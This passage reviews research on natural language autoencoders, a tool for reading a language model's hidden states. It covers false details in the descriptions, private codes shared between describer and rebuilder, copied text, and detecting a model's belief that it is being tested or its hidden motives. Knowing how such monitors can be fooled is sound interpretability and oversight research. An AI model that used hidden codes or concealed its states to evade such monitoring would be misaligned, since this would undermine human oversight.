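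Descriptions are also less stable and slower to produce than cosines, which take a fraction of a second to compute and are the same every time. The describer samples its words at random and writes hundreds of tokens about a single vector. The false alarms with "book" show that descriptions need a baseline, as cosines do. Here, that means describing the differences for several unrelated fine-tuned models and discounting whatever appears in all of them.

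## Whether a good reconstruction makes the description true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training objective of a natural language autoencoder requires its description of a hidden state to be related in meaning to that state. Researchers who read hidden states with this method nevertheless usually reason that if the rebuilder can recover a state from its description, the description must be right about what the state contains. Anthropic explains the method this way and considers "an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction".

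A good reconstruction doesn't by itself show that the description is true. Suppose a describer writes "dog" whenever a state represents a cat and "cat" whenever it represents a dog, and the rebuilder has learned to reverse the swap. The reconstructions would be perfect even though every description is false. Good reconstruction requires only that different states get different descriptions and that the rebuilder has learned which description goes with which state. Real describers are first trained to imitate Claude's summaries, and a penalty keeps them close to that way of writing, so a complete swap is unlikely. Experiments are needed to measure how inaccurate their descriptions are.

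A description can be true of the input text, of the hidden state, or of what the model does with that state, and only claims about the text are easy to check. When the early Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the claim that the user was Russian had little support in the text but was probably accurate about the model.

### False details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the describer for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims the text could confirm or refute. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, reports figures of 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage didn't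 name. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single details.

The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy, so the rebuilder is a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that the rebuilder responds to how close a claim brings it to the right state, and that true claims about the text help most because they usually bring it closest. This would explain why a false but related claim helps at all.

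In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from descriptions written by the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced each claim with a false one instead of deleting it, left the rest of the description alone, and measured the reconstruction again. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the score for a mismatched state and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the method is insensitive. In a control with a topic that the state was sure to encode, it detected the topic only 28% of the time.

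Dingeto's explanation is that the specific facts are mostly missing from the state. Linear probes recovered them about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic. "Missing" can only mean that a simple probe can't read them, because different prompts almost never produce the same state, so the full text is recoverable in principle.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B, found that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the autoencoder's descriptions had no support in the text. Yet the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.219 when these specifics were swapped for others of the same kind, and by only 0.072 when the topics and style were rewritten. This is compatible with Dingeto's result, though the two may seem to conflict. The post changed all the specifics at once, whereas Dingeto changed one claim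 at a time, and the rest of a description can make up for a single change. Some of the swaps also changed the theme. One changed it from maps to payments by replacing Bing Maps with Stripe Payment. A false name can therefore still correctly indicate the topic. For example, a description can name the wrong king but the right dynasty.

The post then reports training with an added reward for names and numbers in the description that also occur in the input text. Over 800 training steps, the share of names and numbers found in the input rose from 12% to 42%, while the variance explained barely moved, from 0.413 to 0.419. Two describers can therefore have almost the same reconstruction score even when one is more than three times as accurate about specifics as the other. But the reward counts only exact matches, so a describer can earn it by copying names.

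In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a broader reward. After training an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B in the usual way, they trained it for 50 more steps, during which Claude Opus 4.8 compared the claims in each description with the text and four possible continuations of it. They rewarded specific, correct claims and penalized false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the describer became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the states.

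Applying a penalty for false claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. One text was an announcement of a Korean language event at Cornell. The ordinary describer wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement", likely at a university. The vaguer description is less likely to be false, but it tells the reader less. A measure of accuracy should therefore also account for how specific the claims are.

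### Hidden codes

A describer and a rebuilder that train together could develop a code that no reader would notice, such as using a certain word order to signal that a text is about law. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting descriptions in ways that preserve their meaning. Paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating into French each lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims and compressing the description to two or three sentences lowered it more, but both rewrites remove information, so the larger drops are poor evidence of a code.

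Dingeto ran similar tests on the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The rebuilder evidently depends on what the words mean, which is good evidence against a code based on exact wording. But these tests can't detect a code based on false claims. If "market" always stood for a forest, a paraphrase or French translation would still mention a market.

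Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories. Each story fills in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The describer receives a state from the middle of the story, before the activity and the ending appear. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the description placed her at a market with a mirror and added that she went on to paint. The description still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score by about 0.1, and changing "paint" lowered it by 0.14, although the state couldn't have contained the activity. Changing the one correct detail, Mia's name, lowered it by only 0.01.

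Such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a different rebuilder, which had never trained on this describer's output. The score depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the affected blanks with the original rebuilder, but on only 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims kept their influence, which they would have lost too if the independent rebuilder were simply weaker.

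Pythia-160M, a small real language model, showed a similar pattern. The score depended on 48% of the words the describer named, but only 6% were true of the text. This doesn't show that the larger autoencoders use private codes, and Dingeto traces the false details in the Qwen2.5-7B descriptions to a different cause. But paraphrase tests alone can't rule out such codes, so researchers should also test descriptions with an independent rebuilder.

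### Copied text

A describer could also score well by quoting the text that produced the state, which the researcher already has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found occasional verbatim quotations. They point out that a describer can't copy the whole text, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the states used in training come from longer texts. But quoting only the end of the text may be enough to score well.

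Bazzani and Mossing tested this with an autoencoder that receives the states at 12 consecutive positions and reconstructs the last one. It explained about 0.8 of the variance. Its descriptions copied runs of 11.2 tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. They then trained a model to reconstruct the state from the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. On a scale where 0.64 counts as zero and perfect reconstruction as 1, the autoencoder scores about 0.44. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the copying a major problem at present, because this version did about as well as the others on most of their tests.

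Dingeto got a much lower score, 0.27, by giving the raw text to the Qwen2.5-7B rebuilder. That rebuilder was trained on descriptions, so part of the gap comes from the unfamiliar format. Bazzani and Mossing trained their rebuilder on raw text, so their result is a fairer measure of how well the hidden state can be rebuilt from the text alone.

*NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, a forum post, trained describers for Qwen3-8B with a penalty on length. A small penalty made descriptions 28% shorter without lowering the variance explained, and a slightly larger one made them about 40% shorter but lowered the variance explained by 0.015. Some of the shortening came from terser wording, but parts of an ordinary description probably do little for reconstruction. Under the heaviest penalty, the describer mostly quoted the last few words of the input, which helps the rebuilder a great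 deal but doesn't help the reader.

The best reply to the copying objection comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers twelve such models, each with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as its secret word. Descriptions of their hidden states contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The describer couldn't have copied a word that wasn't in the text, though it might have guessed it from the hints. Blasi Núñez and colleagues largely ruled this out by recovering secret words from positions before the user's message, where the model hadn't yet given any hints.

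Bazzani and Mossing provide another reply. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, first from the text and then from descriptions of its own hidden states. Qwen guessed more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The information was in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 guessed far better from the text alone. But the descriptions revealed information that Qwen's states contained and that Qwen couldn't report when asked.

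More training doesn't always bring out more of this information. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving and the describer got better at naming secret words, but it became worse at identifying a book's period and the technique behind a mathematical answer. This may be because descriptions have limited space, so details that help the rebuilder leave less room for details that would help an auditor. The point in training with the best reconstruction score may therefore not be the best point to stop.

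### Starting from false descriptions

If training for reconstruction made descriptions more accurate, it should correct a describer that starts out wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start.

Training quickly removed additions that took up space without helping the rebuilder tell states apart. When every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the describer learned to add the sentence, then dropped it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

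False claims were much more persistent. In the main experiment, Claude had to write false statements related to the text. For an advertisement about *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The autoencoder trained on these statements ended up explaining 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one trained on ordinary summaries. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims accurate, compared with 7.6% of the other autoencoder's.

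The result is less bad than it sounds, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else was false. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that last word, scored 0.67. A little accurate information can therefore produce most of the score. The false claims may also help, since they still vary with the topic.

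The ordinary version's accuracy was also low, at 21% after the warm start, and it fell to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such decline. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so its percentages may not apply to Claude. The comparison between the two starting points is still strong evidence that a good reconstruction score doesn't require accurate descriptions, and that much of the accuracy in published autoencoders may come from the warm start.

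### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's main argument is that even a description with no false details about the text could be wrong about what the state does. They divide a description into a part that identifies the state and a part that characterises its role. In their example, the first part is that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The vocabulary alone may be enough for the rebuilder to reconstruct the state. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one whose wording leads to nearly the same vector, would hardly change the score.

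They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is what they would expect if the model first identified the state and then used it to find the capital, and a wrong explanation would have failed this test. Now suppose a rebuilder recovers the same vector from either "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both phrases refer to Texas and get the same score, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

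Dingeto's results support the claim that a false statement can score well if it is close to the truth. In descriptions of Pythia-160M states, replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173. Choosing the false word that best preserved the score lowered it by only 0.022, so someone who deliberately inserted a false claim could avoid about 87% of the drop.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by editing descriptions, for instance from "rewarded" to "penalised". Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can move the rebuilt state, but they argue that the words earn their score only through that movement, and that finding out what the state does took a separate experiment on the model's behaviour. They are right about what the score can establish, but their argument doesn't show that descriptions of a state's role are usually wrong.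 Auditors found a model's hidden motive with the help of descriptions, which is evidence that some are useful.

The distinction matters most for claims that nobody can check directly, such as that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for signs of this belief in descriptions from 50 randomly chosen tokens per response. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed such signs, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. As expected, the signs became more common when the researchers added a direction for test awareness and less common when they subtracted it. The signs also tended to be rarer when the prompts were more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding only "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way. The experiments are good evidence that the descriptions track a real difference between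 tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the difference is a belief.

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and testing the claims about a state's role. To test such a claim, a researcher would edit it, as in the experiment with the rabbit and the mouse, and rebuild the state from the edited description. If the rebuilt state stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference to the real state and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected if the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld also want researchers to publish the error rate for claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

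Dingeto instead changes the target model. During its training, small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from its hidden states, and their errors count towards the model's loss, so the model learns to keep those facts readable. A new probe can then check the describer's claims. In a version of Pythia-160M trained this way, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary version. The check covers only facts chosen in advance, and it shows only that a state stores them, not that the model uses them, since changing the states barely affected what the model did. Further training without the classifiers also soon erased most of the benefit.

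### Cosine similarity returns

Although text passes between the two models, the final score still compares vectors by cosine similarity. Both states have length 1, so the squared error is 2(1 − cosine similarity), and lowering the error raises the similarity.

Suppose the average state has a squared length of 0.5. Since each state has length 1, the variance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A fraction of variance explained of 0.7 then leaves an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of 1 − 0.15/2 = 0.925. For comparison, always guessing the direction of the average state would give about 0.71. If the average state had a squared length of 0.9, the same score of 0.7 would correspond to a cosine of 0.985.

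The fraction of variance explained corrects for this baseline, but not for the way cosine weights directions. Suppose the variance is still 0.5 and one direction in the state is +0.05 when the model suspects a test and −0.05 when it doesn't, with both equally common. If a description leaves this out, the rebuilder's best guess is 0, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the error and lowers a score of 0.7 to 0.695. If the description gets it wrong, the rebuilder is off by 0.1, which adds 0.01 and lowers the score to 0.68. So training favours the truth only slightly here, even if this direction determines what the model does next, and a describer can gain more by quoting the last word.

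A baseline can at least show whether a description carries information about its own text. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, a forum post, recommends comparing each score with the score for a description of another text at the same layer. A random vector is too easy to beat, because any rebuilder that has learned what states at that layer generally look like can do it.

### Would training on effect distance help?

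One way to give more weight to what the model uses is to train the autoencoder on effect distance, so that the describer is rewarded when the rebuilt state leaves the target model's output nearly unchanged. A small component of the state that determines the output would then matter more than a large one that later layers don't use.

Chalnev, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and Bazzani and Mossing all trained with a squared-error or cosine loss. No one seems to have published an attempt to train a natural language autoencoder on effect distance. The closest precedent is the end-to-end sparse autoencoder, whose reconstructed states can end up far from the originals. The same might happen to a natural language autoencoder trained this way.

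Effect distance would penalise a false claim only if the claim changed the output. It wouldn't prevent private codes, since the describer and the rebuilder could still use "market" to mean a forest. It could also stop rewarding accuracy about anything that doesn't affect the next token. If a model is about to write "four" after "Two plus two is", a description about the number of legs on a horse could produce a state with the same effect and earn the same reward. Measuring the output over the following sentences would catch some of these errors, because texts about arithmetic and horses usually continue differently.
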